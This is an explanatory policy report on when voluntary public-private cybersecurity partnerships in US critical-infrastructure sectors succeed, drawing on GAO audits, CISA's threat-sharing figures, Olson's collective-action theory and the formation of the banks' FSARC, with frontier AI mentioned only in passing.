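# Which industries make voluntary security partnerships work, and what that implies for frontier AI

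## What is a voluntary security partnership, and what counts as success?

A voluntary security partnership is an arrangement in which private firms and a government share information about threats, or agree on protective measures, without a legal duty to do so. Governments mostly use them to protect critical infrastructure, meaning the power grid, water systems, payment networks and other services whose failure would hurt many people besides the company's own customers. They do so mainly because private firms own infrastructure that the whole public has an interest in keeping running. In the United States, private firms own most of it, as the MIT researchers Atkins and Lawson point out in *Integration of Effort* (2021). A government can regulate these firms, pay for the protection itself, or ask the firms to cooperate. For about two decades the United States has mostly asked, though it has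 backed the request with more regulation in some industries than in others.

The information that firms share is often very technical, typically a cyber threat indicator such as the internet address of a server that attackers are using or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A firm that receives such an address in time can block it before the same attackers reach the firm. The protective measures vary more. Some partnerships agree on little beyond a yearly exercise, while others agree on a common list of security practices.

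### How a US sector partnership is built

The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, financial services, water and chemicals, and organizes protection by sector. A typical sector has four bodies.

The sector council (officially the Sector Coordinating Council) represents the industry. Its members are owners, operators and trade associations. Their functions include working on the sector's security plan, commenting on government research priorities, preparing exercises and drafting voluntary practices, according to *Sector Coordinating Councils* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that coordinates the whole system.

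The industry's counterpart is the government council, made up of federal, state, local and tribal officials. CISA's *Government Coordinating Councils* describes the council's routine work as planning and settling issues among the agencies. The department responsible for the sector, known as the lead agency, chairs the council. The Treasury leads for finance, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water, and CISA for eight sectors including chemicals and information technology. Between meetings, the lead agency maintains the relationship with the industry, studies its risks and offers help such as training and security assessments.

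The fourth body, the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), belongs to its members. Visner (2026), testifying to a House subcommittee for the Space ISAC, said that its industry and academic members lead it and provide most of its funding, and that it has written agreements with several US agencies and with authorities in countries such as Australia, Canada and France. Day to day, an ISAC produces notices for its members. Many are warnings, and some are administrative, such as WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, which explained to water utilities how the government had reorganised the councils. People new to the subject often confuse the ISAC, which handles threats, with the sector council, which handles policy and plans.

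Suppose attackers get into the control system of a mid-sized water utility. In a voluntary partnership, the response depends on the utility choosing to tell the ISAC. If it does, the ISAC's analysts remove its name and send the technical details to other utilities so that they can check their own systems. The EPA, as lead agency, brings in other federal agencies and passes what they know back to the operators. The government council gets federal and state officials to agree on what to tell people. The sector council connects operators, associations and suppliers with the government, and collects the industry's questions and needs.

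The councils now operate under a new legal framework. DHS abolished the old one, an advisory council called CIPAC, in March 2025 and replaced it with ANCHOR-CI in July 2026. Industries used to pick their own representatives, but CISA's director now has final approval over who takes part, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. CISA's page still describes sector councils as "self-organized and self-governed", which fits the old system better. The new framework also allows regional and cross-sector councils, and councils for industries that never fit clearly into any of the 16 sectors. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* lists cloud providers, data centre operators and "advanced technology firms" among them.

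Other countries divide roles between industry and government differently. In Australia, owners and operators meet in sector groups much like American sector councils, but the groups belong to a government programme, the Trusted Information Sharing Network, which a federal department runs. The American changes of 2026 are a step toward this government-run model.

### The claim under test

A common view is that these partnerships work in concentrated, already-regulated industries with shared threats and mature trade associations. The standard examples are finance and electricity. The same view holds that they fail in fragmented sectors, which have many firms, often small, with dissimilar operations and few prior ties. Versions of this idea go back at least to official reviews in 2006 and 2008. The view combines four characteristics that need separate definitions.

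Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of an industry's activity. A concentrated industry can still have many firms, for example if five companies hold 80% of the market and two thousand small ones share the rest. The argument for concentration is that a few large firms can meet in one room, and that each is big enough to gain from its own contribution even if others free ride, meaning they benefit without contributing.

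Existing regulation means that some authority can already inspect the firms and penalise them over security or something close to it. The threat of regulation is the firms' expectation that rules will follow if voluntary action fails, and it can be strong even in an industry with no regulator.

A shared threat is one that faces several firms at once, or that harms other firms when it hits one. If hackers steal the savings of one bank's customers, customers of other banks may start to worry too. *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats a sense of urgency as part of what bonds the public and private sides and lets a partnership last.

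A mature association is a trade body that had staff, dues and working relationships before the security problem arose. Firms that belong to one don't have to build trust and an organisation just when they need both.

The common view leaves out rivalry, which is how hard firms compete for customers, staff and investment. Rivalry may well work against a partnership, since competitors can use a firm's admission of a break-in to win customers from it. Rivalry can be strong even in a concentrated market, as when two companies hold the whole market and compete for every customer.

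The standard examples are weak evidence about which characteristics of an industry make a security partnership work. Banking, for instance, has heavy regulation, old trade associations and a shared interest in public confidence, so if its partnership works, any of the three could be the reason. Industries that have some of these characteristics but not others are more informative. Before comparing industries, though, we need to define what it means for a partnership to "work", because people mean very different things by it.

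### A ladder of success

It helps to put the possible meanings in order, from the easiest to observe to the hardest:

1. The body forms. Example: the space industry sets up its ISAC in 2019.
2. Firms join. Example: by 2020, 252 organisations outside the federal government are taking part in the government's indicator-sharing programme.
3. Firms contribute useful information. Example: a bank finds a malicious server and sends its address to other banks early enough for them to block it.
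4. Firms change their practice. Example: a utility fixes a weakness after a government adviser's assessment points it out.
5. Harm falls. Example: members have fewer break-ins, or shorter outages, than they would have had without the partnership.

The order is not strict. A firm can read every alert and improve its defences without ever contributing anything. That benefits its customers, even though it is bad for the partnership as an exchange. Still, success at a lower step does not guarantee success at a higher one, and there is less evidence at each step up.

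CISA lists government councils for all 16 sectors and industry councils for nearly all of them, so the existence of a council is now almost no evidence of how well an industry cooperates. Whatever separates finance from the supposed failures must be something beyond having formed a council.

### Joining and contributing

The best numbers on joining and contributing come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA created in 2016, under a 2015 information-sharing law that has since lapsed and come back on short extensions. A participant's computers send indicators to CISA, which removes the sender's identity and passes the indicators on, machine to machine, to everyone else on the service. The DHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, has reviewed the service repeatedly. The newest figures are in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber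 Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Of these, outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in CISA's threat sharing system fell by 65% from its peak. The auditors attributed the decline partly to CISA doing too little to recruit and keep participants. A 2024 review had already criticised the decline and the lack of information about the programme's cost, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

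The volume of indicators does not track participation, and it is a poor measure of cooperation because a single contributor can change it so much. In 2021 half the participants were gone, but volume dropped by less than a fifth. In 2022 it collapsed because one federal agency, the source of about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing. In 2024 it recovered, rising tenfold in a year, because one private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on data from its own customers. That platform supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million. Most other participants may have shared about as much as before.

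It is harder to say whether the indicators were useful. DHS OIG (2022) found that participation had grown in 2019 and 2020 but that CISA had made limited progress on quality. Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) reported the same finding in terms of its effect on users, who were not always getting what they needed to deal with a threat. Three years later, the auditors checked 34 unclassified items from 2023 and 2024 and judged them timely and adequate, and the participants they spoke to called the free service useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants they asked for views responded, all of them private organisations, and these were probably not typical of the service's users.

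CISA officials also told the auditors that users were bothered less by the volume of data than by the difficulty of finding what applied to their own sector. Some users skip uncategorised data and prefer feeds made for their industry. This modestly supports organising by sector. It also suggests that some of those who left AIS may have kept sharing through an ISAC or a commercial service. One participant can also represent many firms, since an ISAC with hundreds of members can join as a single user. The AIS figures are good evidence that a voluntary programme can lose most of its participants in three years, but the published totals aren't broken down by sector, so they don't show whether banks stayed longer than water utilities.

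### Changed practice and reduced harm

Hardly anyone has measured success higher up the ladder. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (GAO-16-79, 2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 15 of the 16 sectors. All the lead agencies used several channels to share cybersecurity information with their industries, but only the departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services had established performance metrics, each for one sector. For the other 12 sectors, the lead agencies had no full set of measures of whether their work was effective or how secure the sector was. One reason was that they relied on private firms to volunteer the data, so the voluntary nature of the partnerships also made them hard to evaluate.

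GAO asked the agencies to fix this and has tracked the results. DHS satisfied GAO for its eight sectors, partly with a questionnaire that organisations receive after a CISA adviser has assessed their security. The answers let CISA count how many have planned, scheduled or carried out the suggested improvements. In transportation, the agencies surveyed participants in a 2017 exercise programme on what they had learned about five topics, such as phishing and password policy, and how likely they were to act on it. Both are attempts to measure changes in practice, but planning a change or being likely to make one does not mean it was made. GAO accepted the transportation survey but noted that it did not capture outcomes across the sector.

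The two departments that lead on food and agriculture told GAO they had no plans to develop metrics, because the relationship was voluntary and the industry gave little feedback. GAO's recommendation to the EPA was still open in February 2026, more than ten years after the audit. By then, a task force had proposed creating a short list of basic practices that every water utility should adopt. A working group was to write the list during 2026, and the EPA could then consider ways to assess the sector's performance against it. The EPA expected to finish in December 2026.

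Finance is often cited as a partnership that works, but in September 2020 GAO found that the Treasury, the sector's lead agency, had still not fully established metrics for its progress. GAO replaced its old recommendation with a more demanding one. Finance's reputation may be deserved, but it must rest on something other than a sector-wide measure by the Treasury. Energy, the other common example, did have metrics in 2015, so missing data alone doesn't explain why these two sectors are well regarded.

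Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether partnerships reduce harm. Firms that join tend to have security staff already, so comparing members with non-members would make a partnership look more effective than it is. Good information sharing also uncovers more incidents, so the threat can appear to grow even when a partnership is working. The disasters that governments worry about most are so rare that a decade without one is only weak evidence of success.

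Part of the trouble, according to *Defining Success and Mapping the Road Ahead for Public-Private Partnership* (2021), is that the US government had never set out in strategic terms what its policy of voluntary partnership was for. The Center for Internet Security essay, published shortly after the discovery of the SolarWinds cyberattack, says the result was a patchwork of reactions to whichever threat had come up last. It quotes Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency official, who defines success as a more mature approach to cybersecurity. On the ladder, that is changed practice, which is probably the highest rung at which whole industries can be compared.

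For now, researchers who compare industries have to rely on the judgement of people involved. Atkins and Lawson (2021), in *An Improvised Patchwork*, drew on public documents and interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. They found that partnerships had worked much better in some sectors than in others. The best predictors of success appeared to be the nature of the cyber threat to firms' operations and the regulatory pressure on the firms, with competition within the industry also playing a part. A security manager is well placed to know whether the company changed its defences because of a warning, but it is much harder for anyone to know whether an attack would otherwise have succeeded. The people interviewed had also often spent years building the partnerships they were judging.

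## What do comparisons across industries find?

Since 2006, several official bodies and academics have compared security partnerships across US industries, mostly by interviewing the people who run them. The three most detailed comparisons all link success to a history of working with government, which often came from regulation. The evidence that concentration helps is much weaker. There are fewer than twenty sectors to compare, and nobody has separated the effects of these characteristics.

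### What council leaders told GAO in 2006

The broadest comparison is an early one by GAO. Between October 2005 and August 2006, it interviewed officials responsible for all 17 sectors that then existed, the leaders of 14 industry councils and a representative of the railways. It asked them what had helped or hindered them in setting up a council and drafting a protection plan. The report's main finding is its title, *Progress Coordinating Government and Private Sector Efforts Varies by Sectors' Characteristics*.

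Forming a council is the weakest sign that a partnership is succeeding, and drafting a plan is only slightly stronger. The plans only had to explain how a sector would identify its most important assets and assess the risks to them, so a sector could finish its plan before any company had changed anything.

GAO's clearest contrast is between nuclear power and health care. It describes the nuclear industry as uniform, with a long history of collaboration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already issued security guidelines, which made planning easier, and the industry's plan was nearly complete by August 2006. Health care had more than 6,500 hospitals, 492,000 outpatient facilities and almost 70,000 nursing and residential homes, most of which had little to do with each other from day to day. The sector started a council in 2003, reorganised it in 2006, and was still looking for a mix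 of members that everyone would accept as representative. A federal health official told GAO that most organisations in the sector had few strong, lasting incentives to work together on security. Some drug companies had vigorous security programmes, but they ran them to solve their own problems.

This fits the common view but doesn't show which part of it is right, because nuclear power has fewer operators than health care and they are also more alike, more closely regulated and more familiar with each other.

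The interviews give some idea of how regulation might help. People from finance and nuclear power said their industries were already used to dealing with federal officials, so forming a council was not very difficult. At the planning stage, 13 of the 17 government councils and 10 of the industry councils said earlier relationships had helped.

Some of these relationships did not come from regulation. The Department of Energy had prepared a protection plan with the energy industry before 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the new date and fail. Officials said the plan and the contacts they had made were useful years later. Phone companies, electricity suppliers and technology firms had a history of working together to keep services running during disruptions. A common deadline or a run of emergencies can apparently give firms and officials a reason to keep meeting,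 as a regulator does.

GAO also counted how many councils named each obstacle:

| Stage | Obstacle | Government councils (of 17) | Industry representatives (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a council | Difficulty working with DHS | 3 | 8 |
| Forming a council | Reluctance to share sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
| Forming a council | No earlier working relationships | 4 | 4 |
| Drafting a plan | No final national plan to follow | 6 | 6 |
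| Drafting a plan | Dissimilar members | 3 | 5 |

Industry representatives complained most often about the government. A third complained that council members were too dissimilar, and about a quarter that members lacked earlier relationships. Council leaders said that DHS staff changed too often, communicated poorly and didn't understand the industries they worked with. A DHS official replied that turnover should not have affected the forming of councils, because the department's guidance stayed the same whoever held the job, but accepted that turnover could damage trust later.

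These counts are somewhat at odds with the common view, though they don't measure how serious each obstacle was. Having nothing in common might stop members from forming a council at all, while a slow reply from DHS is only annoying. The counts also suggest that some of the apparent difference between industries may be a difference between government departments. DHS was the lead agency for ten sectors, while finance had the Treasury and water had the EPA, both of which had dealt with their industries for decades. Nuclear power is a counterexample, since DHS led that sector too, but the nuclear companies also had a regulator they knew well.

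Companies were reluctant to share information because whatever they told a council might become public under a federal law on open advisory committees. Competitors could then read it, and the companies could be sued for not having disclosed their weaknesses. In March 2006 DHS set up CIPAC, the advisory council it abolished in 2025, and exempted it from that law. GAO thought it was too soon to know whether this had led to more sharing.

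### Do the dates fit the common view?

GAO's report also contains the dates on which each sector formed its council and its ISAC, and these allow a simple test. If the common view is right, concentrated and regulated industries should generally have organised first and fragmented ones last. Here are the 15 sectors that had a private side, roughly in the order in which they formed councils:

| Sector | First ISAC | Industry council |
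|---|---|---|
| Finance | October 1999 | June 2002 |
| Emergency services | October 2000 | July 2003 |
| Food and agriculture | February 2002 | June 2004 |
| Chemicals | April 2002 | June 2004 |
| Energy | October 2000 | June 2004 |
| Nuclear power | None | September 2004 |
| Water | December 2002 | September 2004 |
| Postal and shipping | None | December 2004 |
| Dams | None | May 2005 |
| Telecommunications | January 2000 | May 2005 |
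| Commercial facilities | February 2003 | Autumn 2005 |
| Information technology | December 2000 | January 2006 |
| Health care | None | Begun 2003, reorganised 2006 |
| Defence contractors | None | August 2006 |
| Transportation | May 2002 | None by August 2006 |

The two ends of the table seem to support the common view. Finance came first, and transportation, which ranges from airlines to trucking, came last. Federal officials blamed transportation's delay on the sector's variety. The commercial facilities sector, which includes casinos, stadiums and office buildings, was also late.

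The industries in the middle fit the pattern much less well. Emergency services, which consists of many separate fire, police and ambulance organisations, had a council more than a year before nuclear power did. Food and agriculture organised in the same month as energy. The water sector, with more than 53,000 drinking water systems, formed its council in the same month as the nuclear industry. Defence contractors took until August 2006, although they all deal with the Pentagon and have obvious reasons to care about security. Information technology was also late, despite having some of the largest companies in the world. This counts against concentration as an explanation but not against regulation, because the industry was lightly regulated.

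The ISAC dates give a different order. Finance, telecommunications, electricity, emergency services and information technology all had an ISAC by the end of 2000. This order fits the common view better, since its two standard examples are both near the front. But nuclear power and defence contractors had no ISAC in 2006. Information technology is near the front or near the back, depending on which date one uses.

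The date an industry formed its council is a poor measure of how much it cooperates. An industry that already cooperates through its regulator may not need a council. The telecommunications and commercial facilities councils formed only months apart, but GAO lists the first as mature and the second as new, presumably because the phone companies had already worked together for years. The government's priorities also affected the order in which councils formed. DHS helped the food industry set up its council when officials were worried about terrorists attacking the food supply.

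Food is also an example of a sector that formed its council early but had trouble later. Farms, processing plants and restaurants need different kinds of protection, and representatives of the sector told GAO that this made it harder to write a plan.

Progress on the plans fits the common view somewhat better. In the summer of 2006, the nuclear and chemical sectors expected to finish ahead of the deadline, while transportation had only started on the plans for its separate industries and commercial facilities had an outline. At most, the dates rule out the claim that fragmented sectors cannot organise themselves. Some did so quickly, but the dates do not show whether they then achieved anything.

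### What industry executives concluded in 2008

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, presents nearly all of the common view in its *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Strategic Assessment* (2008). It names uniform operations, a small number of well-resourced firms, a culture of security, interconnection between firms and a history with government as traits that matter. Interconnection is close to what the common view calls a shared threat, because trouble at one firm spreads to others. Regulation isn't listed separately, but it is one of the main ways an industry acquires a history with government.

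That omission is easier to understand given who did the work. Two of the three people in charge were company presidents, and the third was a retired police chief. Their study group included managers from IBM, Verizon, Cisco and several utilities, and a separate panel of senior executives included people from ExxonMobil, FedEx and Dow Chemical. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council said it preferred partnership to regulation, which it considered less efficient and less effective and likely to create antagonism.

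It was also judging something it had helped create, since it had advised DHS on the design of the partnership model in 2005. Two contractors that DHS had paid to support the sector partnerships, Energetics and SRA International, provided staff for the study.

The list of traits may still be right, since executives who have sat on these councils know a lot about what makes them work. But their verdict that the partnership "has been successful" deserves less weight than the problems they admitted. Some sector councils had been slow to form, others were active but short of resources, and a few were largely inactive. Some companies also found the value of taking part less clear as threats seemed to recede and the demands on them grew. This suggests that fixed traits can't be the whole explanation, because an industry's interest in cooperating can fade while its firms and regulator stay the same.

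The council's examples of success don't match its list of traits very well either. It says that chemical plants, nuclear plants, water systems and transportation networks had all become safer and more secure, but water has tens of thousands of operators, and transportation was the only sector that had not formed a council by the time of GAO's review.

### Threats to operations and pressure from regulators

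Atkins and Lawson provide the most useful comparison, because they set out to explain why cybersecurity policy had worked in some sectors but not others. Their two main predictors, the threat to firms' operations and regulatory pressure, overlap with the common view but aren't quite the same.

Atkins and Lawson's finding is about threats that stop a firm from working, which are different from threats that many firms share. If hackers shut down the computers that control a pipeline, the company can't deliver fuel and starts losing money immediately. It has a strong reason to want warnings and advice, even if no other pipeline company is in danger. By contrast, a retailer whose customer records are stolen can keep its shops open, and its customers suffer much of the harm. Even if many retailers face the same hackers, each may still have only a modest reason to act.

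Atkins and Lawson judged US policy toward each sector as a whole, and they describe that policy as a set of partnerships with "varying degrees of regulation". If a regulator orders power companies to fix a weakness and the companies obey, the policy has succeeded, but the companies haven't cooperated voluntarily. So the link between regulatory pressure and success could mean two different things. Pressure may push firms into real cooperation, for example because they hope to avoid stricter rules. Or the rules may improve security directly, with the partnership getting some of the credit. The difference matters a lot for an industry with few rules, such as frontier AI, because a believable threat of regulation might be enough in the first case but would not be in the second.

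Concentration isn't one of the two main predictors. Atkins and Lawson advise policymakers to consider a sector's size and complexity, the nature of its competition, and its long-standing relationships with government. Of these, size and complexity are the closest to concentration. Having few firms may still help, but this makes concentration look less important than the common view suggests.

When they discuss rivalry, they refer to the nature of the competition within an industry, which suggests that how firms compete may matter as well as how hard they compete. Two power companies that serve different regions have little to lose by helping each other, unlike two software companies that want the same customer.

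Atkins and Lawson also found that agencies are better at building partnerships when they have a strong history in their sector, expertise in cybersecurity and resources to help firms. This matches the complaints industry leaders made about DHS in 2006. The government's side of the partnership is also one of the easier things to change, since a government can hire and keep experts but can't merge 53,000 water systems into a few. However, CSC 2.0 (2023), the successor to a congressional commission on cybersecurity, concluded that gradual reform was not improving the lead agencies enough and urged the government to become a better partner.

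According to Atkins and Lawson, cooperation in every sector requires a lot of trust, which often starts with personal relationships and grows through repeated dealings. GAO reached a similar conclusion in 2001, when it studied organisations that share information about cyber threats. If trust belongs to particular people, a partnership can lose it when they change jobs, even in an industry with every favourable trait. Even in finance, the usual model for other sectors, "considerable gaps remain", according to *Cooperation amidst competition* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021).

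### Is there anything to check these judgements against?

All of these comparisons rest on participants' judgement, so a measure of what firms actually do would help. An obvious one is how much they use the voluntary framework of cybersecurity standards and procedures published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is open to firms in any sector. If partnerships work better in finance and nuclear power, firms there might be expected to use it more.

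In 2022 GAO examined whether the lead agencies knew how widely firms in their sectors had adopted the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the agencies had determined adoption in only three of the 16 sectors (defence contractors, government facilities and water), using methods such as surveys and technical assessments. They had taken first steps in another four, including energy and information technology.

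The lead agencies for the remaining nine sectors had done nothing to measure adoption of the framework. These sectors included those with the best reputations in 2006, finance and nuclear power, and those with the worst, health care and commercial facilities. Banks may well use the framework more than anyone, and regulators inspect their security in other ways. But the lead agencies had no sector-wide adoption figures that could show whether finance or health care deserved its reputation.

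Other studies are more useful for understanding partnerships in general than for ranking industries. CSIS drew on 38 interviews with people in government, business and academia, which would be only two or three per sector even if spread evenly. The political scientist Chris Koski reviewed the partnership model in 2015 and found several problems that make it hard to call the model a success in any sector. According to a summary of his work in The Intersector Project's *Research to Practice*, one problem is that the government has never settled what counts as critical infrastructure. Its list has ranged from energy and transportation to agriculture and historical monuments, which left people unsure who was supposed to do what.

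Two decades after GAO's interviews, assessments of these partnerships remain mixed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress. It also notes that some government initiatives have attracted little interest.

### Why the characteristics are so hard to separate

There are too few sectors to compare every combination of characteristics. If each of the common view's four characteristics is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, and adding rivalry as a fifth makes 32. In 2006 only 15 sectors had a private side, so most combinations had no example and few had two to compare.

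Industry characteristics also tend to occur together, which makes their effects harder to separate. Regulation gives firms a reason to form associations that can speak for them. Large firms attract regulators, and they can also afford security staff and association dues. To isolate the effect of regulation, a researcher would want two industries that are alike in everything else, but nuclear power and health care differ in many other ways.

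A few sectors have an unusual mix of traits. Water has a regulator and long-established associations, but a huge number of operators. Information technology has giant companies and few rules. But conclusions from two or three such cases are fragile. For instance, if the defence contractors formed a council late only because they already had good channels to the Pentagon, their delay is not evidence against the common view.

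Asking participants what made them successful is also somewhat circular. GAO mostly interviewed the leaders of the councils under review, and it warned that they didn't necessarily speak for every member. Participants will tend to credit good relationships if their council came together easily and mention the lack of them if it struggled, but good relationships are partly what people mean when they say that a partnership works. To show that relationships cause success, a researcher would have to measure them before the partnership began, and none of these studies did.

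The last difficulty is that the government decides what a sector is, so some of the evidence that fragmented sectors fail is evidence that it drew the boundaries in the wrong places. It recognised 17 sectors in 2006 and 18 in 2008, and it now recognises 16. Transportation counts as a failure because it had no council in August 2006, but the railways had created their own ISAC in May 2002. Federal officials had grouped them with airlines, shipping companies and truckers, and it was this combined sector that failed to organise. The owners of casinos, stadiums and office buildings had also never acted as one sector before the government made them one, and they dealt with this by splitting their council into eight smaller groups.

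Atkins and Lawson later proposed a policy under which sector boundaries would matter less. They called the existing strategy flawed and argued that the government should work closely, in whatever way suits each industry, with the relatively few firms whose failure would endanger the wider system. Even a sector with thousands of companies could then have an effective partnership if those firms were willing to cooperate.

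## Do partnerships work better when an industry has few firms?

The theoretical case for small groups comes mainly from the economist Mancur Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), his study of goods that benefit every member of a group whether or not that member contributed, argued that a common interest is often not enough to make people organise, as political scientists had often assumed it was. Each person would still prefer the others to contribute. Olson concluded that self-interested people won't contribute to a good they all want unless their group is quite small or something such as coercion changes their incentives. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, this became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

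### Who would pay for a sharing centre?

Suppose a centre that warns an industry about attacks costs 10 a year to run, and its warnings are worth 100 a year to the industry, with each firm benefiting in proportion to its size. A firm with a 20% share of the industry gets warnings worth 20, so it gains 10 even if it pays the whole cost itself. In an industry of 1,000 equal firms, each gets warnings worth only 0.1 and would lose 9.9 by paying alone, so the centre may go unfunded even though its warnings are worth ten times its cost.

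More generally, a firm gains from paying alone if its share of the benefit is greater than the cost divided by the total benefit. Here that threshold is 10 divided by 100, or 10%.

| Industry | Largest firm's share | Value of the warnings to that firm | Its net gain from paying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal firms | 20% | 20 | +10 |
| 10 equal firms | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 equal firms | 0.1% | 0.1 | −9.9 |
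| 1,000 firms, one with a 20% share | 20% | 20 | +10 |

An industry of 1,000 firms can therefore get its centre if one firm is big enough. Olson likewise thought a group of unequal members was more likely to provide itself with a collective good than an otherwise identical group of equals.

The 1,000 equal firms could also share the cost. Each would pay 0.01 and get back ten times as much, but would do slightly better by not paying while the others did. Among five firms, everyone would notice who hadn't paid, but probably no one would among 1,000.

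If one big firm pays for the centre, the centre will probably be too small, because the firm counts only its own benefit. If spending 1 more would produce warnings worth another 4 to the industry, the big firm would get just 0.8 of that and wouldn't spend the money. The small firms also benefit without contributing. In the last row of the table, 999 firms get warnings worth 80 and pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The big firm could threaten to close the centre unless the small firms contributed, but the threat isn't very believable, because the big firm would lose more than any of them.

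### Objections to the group-size claim

Olson's claim about size has had many critics. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argued that the claim clearly holds only when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. Many goods cost about the same however many people use them, and for those goods, a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to pay.

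One of their examples is a computer centre that needs one user to pay for a network connection. If one user in a hundred has the interest and the money, a centre with 10 users has about a 10% chance of getting connected. With 100 users the chance is about 60%, and with 1,000 a connection is almost certain.

A group also needs fewer contributors when some members would give more than others. Buying a $125 software package takes 25 contributors if every member would give $5. Oliver and Marwell calculated that if the amounts vary around the same average, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 could cover the price, as could the 16 most generous in a group of 10,000.

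Writing a threat warning takes about the same effort whether 50 or 5,000 firms read it. But when the help involves visiting a utility to find the weaknesses in its control system, twice as many utilities need roughly twice as many visits. A large number of firms should therefore be only a minor obstacle to sending out warnings but a serious one to hands-on help. This matters because a firm without security staff may need hands-on help before it can change its practice.

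Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) reached a similar conclusion by modelling groups that compete for a prize, such as a favourable government decision. Larger groups do better if the burden of giving an extra hour or dollar rises fast enough as a member gives more, because a large group can spread the work. If that burden doubles when a member's contribution doubles, the larger group has the better chance of winning even if its members have to divide the prize. Staff time may well behave this way, since a security manager can spare a first hour each week more easily than a tenth hour. But the model is about contests between groups, so it applies better to lobbying than to sharing warnings.

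Groups of any size can also reduce free riding by limiting benefits to members. An ISAC can share its alerts only with firms that pay dues, so the alerts aren't a pure collective good, and firms that don't join mostly go without them. But members can still free ride by receiving alerts without reporting attacks of their own, because paying dues doesn't oblige them to report.

### Few firms, dominant firms and similar firms

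People who call an industry "concentrated" may mean that it has few firms, that a few firms dominate it, or that its firms are alike. Each of these features helps a partnership in a different way.

When an industry has few firms, they can more easily meet, agree and notice who isn't contributing. Government officials can also get to know every company. Even in an industry with thousands of firms, dominant ones can pay for a centre that the rest use. Similarity between firms doesn't help fund a partnership, but it makes what they share more useful. If two power plants run the same control software, a weakness found at one matters to the other, and a single list of security practices can suit both.

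Nuclear power's operators are few and similar, so the success of their partnerships can't show which of these traits matters. Finance and electricity are better tests because they clearly lack one of the two.

### Finance and electricity are not small

The United States has thousands of banks. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's ISAC, had nearly 7,000 member firms in 2020, with users in more than 70 countries, according to its *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency* (2020). The United States also has about 3,300 electric utilities, according to NAWC (2026), an association of private water companies.

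Finance also includes many kinds of firms. The sector council's members, listed on CISA's *Financial Services Sector* page, include banks, the insurer AIG, the exchange operator CME Group, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the mortgage company Fannie Mae. If finance is a success, the reason can't be that it has a small number of similar firms, though it does have a core of very large ones.

In 2016 that core set up an organisation of its own. The chief executives of eight banks met that year to discuss protecting the systems that much of American finance depends on. The banks were JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY Mellon and State Street. In October, FS-ISAC (2016) announced that they had formed the Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center (FSARC) to address systemic risk, the danger that a failure in one place will spread through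 the financial system. Fortune's *U.S. Banking Group Forms Unit Aimed at Reducing Cyber Risk* (2016) described the group as the six biggest US banks plus custody banks, which hold investments on behalf of others and so can matter to the system for reasons other than size.

FSARC started inside FS-ISAC, but it set its own membership criteria and funded and governed itself, according to CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center*. This looks a lot like the last row of the table, because a few firms among thousands had so much at stake that they were willing to pay for something others could use.

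The government played a part in the banks' decision, though. Earlier that year, DHS had told all eight that it considered them critical infrastructure, meaning that a cyberattack on any one could cause a regional or national catastrophe. FS-ISAC's chief of staff told CyberScoop that this contributed to the decision. A week before the announcement, regulators had also advanced a plan for tougher cybersecurity standards at the largest banks, as American Banker's *FS-ISAC Establishes Big Bank Group to Tackle Systemic Risk* reported. It is hard to know whether the eight would have organised themselves without either push.

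At FSARC's launch, FS-ISAC promised to share FSARC's findings and advice on reducing risk with the rest of its members. A small bank could then read analysis it could never have afforded to produce. In *Mitigating cyber risks through information sharing*, Korte, a former security officer at a community bank, argues that sharing lets firms with limited resources deal with threats before they do harm and helps them follow regulators' guidelines. Korte writes as a practitioner and does not compare members with non-members, but the argument explains why a small bank might see membership as good value.

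In October 2020, FSARC left FS-ISAC and became the Analysis & Resilience Center (ARC), with members from both finance and energy. The chief executive of Southern Company, a large power company, joined the executive committee of its board. FS-ISAC and ARC said they would keep working together "where appropriate", a vaguer commitment to small banks than the one made in 2016.

ARC is also evidence against the idea that members have to be alike. Banks and power companies do different things, but the largest of them have security teams and worry about attacks by foreign governments. A giant bank may have more in common with a giant power company on security than with a rural credit union.

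A small group also allows work that would be impossible with 7,000 firms. Carnegie Endowment's *The National Security Implications of Cyber Attacks Against the Financial Sector* proposes that analysts from the designated banks and the intelligence agencies work side by side, and that both write and rehearse plans for responding to attacks. This would cost far more per firm than an email alert, and each additional firm would give more people access to secrets. But having a small group was not enough to bring about closer cooperation. About two years after FSARC's launch, the paper described cooperation as still "mired in stale models of information sharing".

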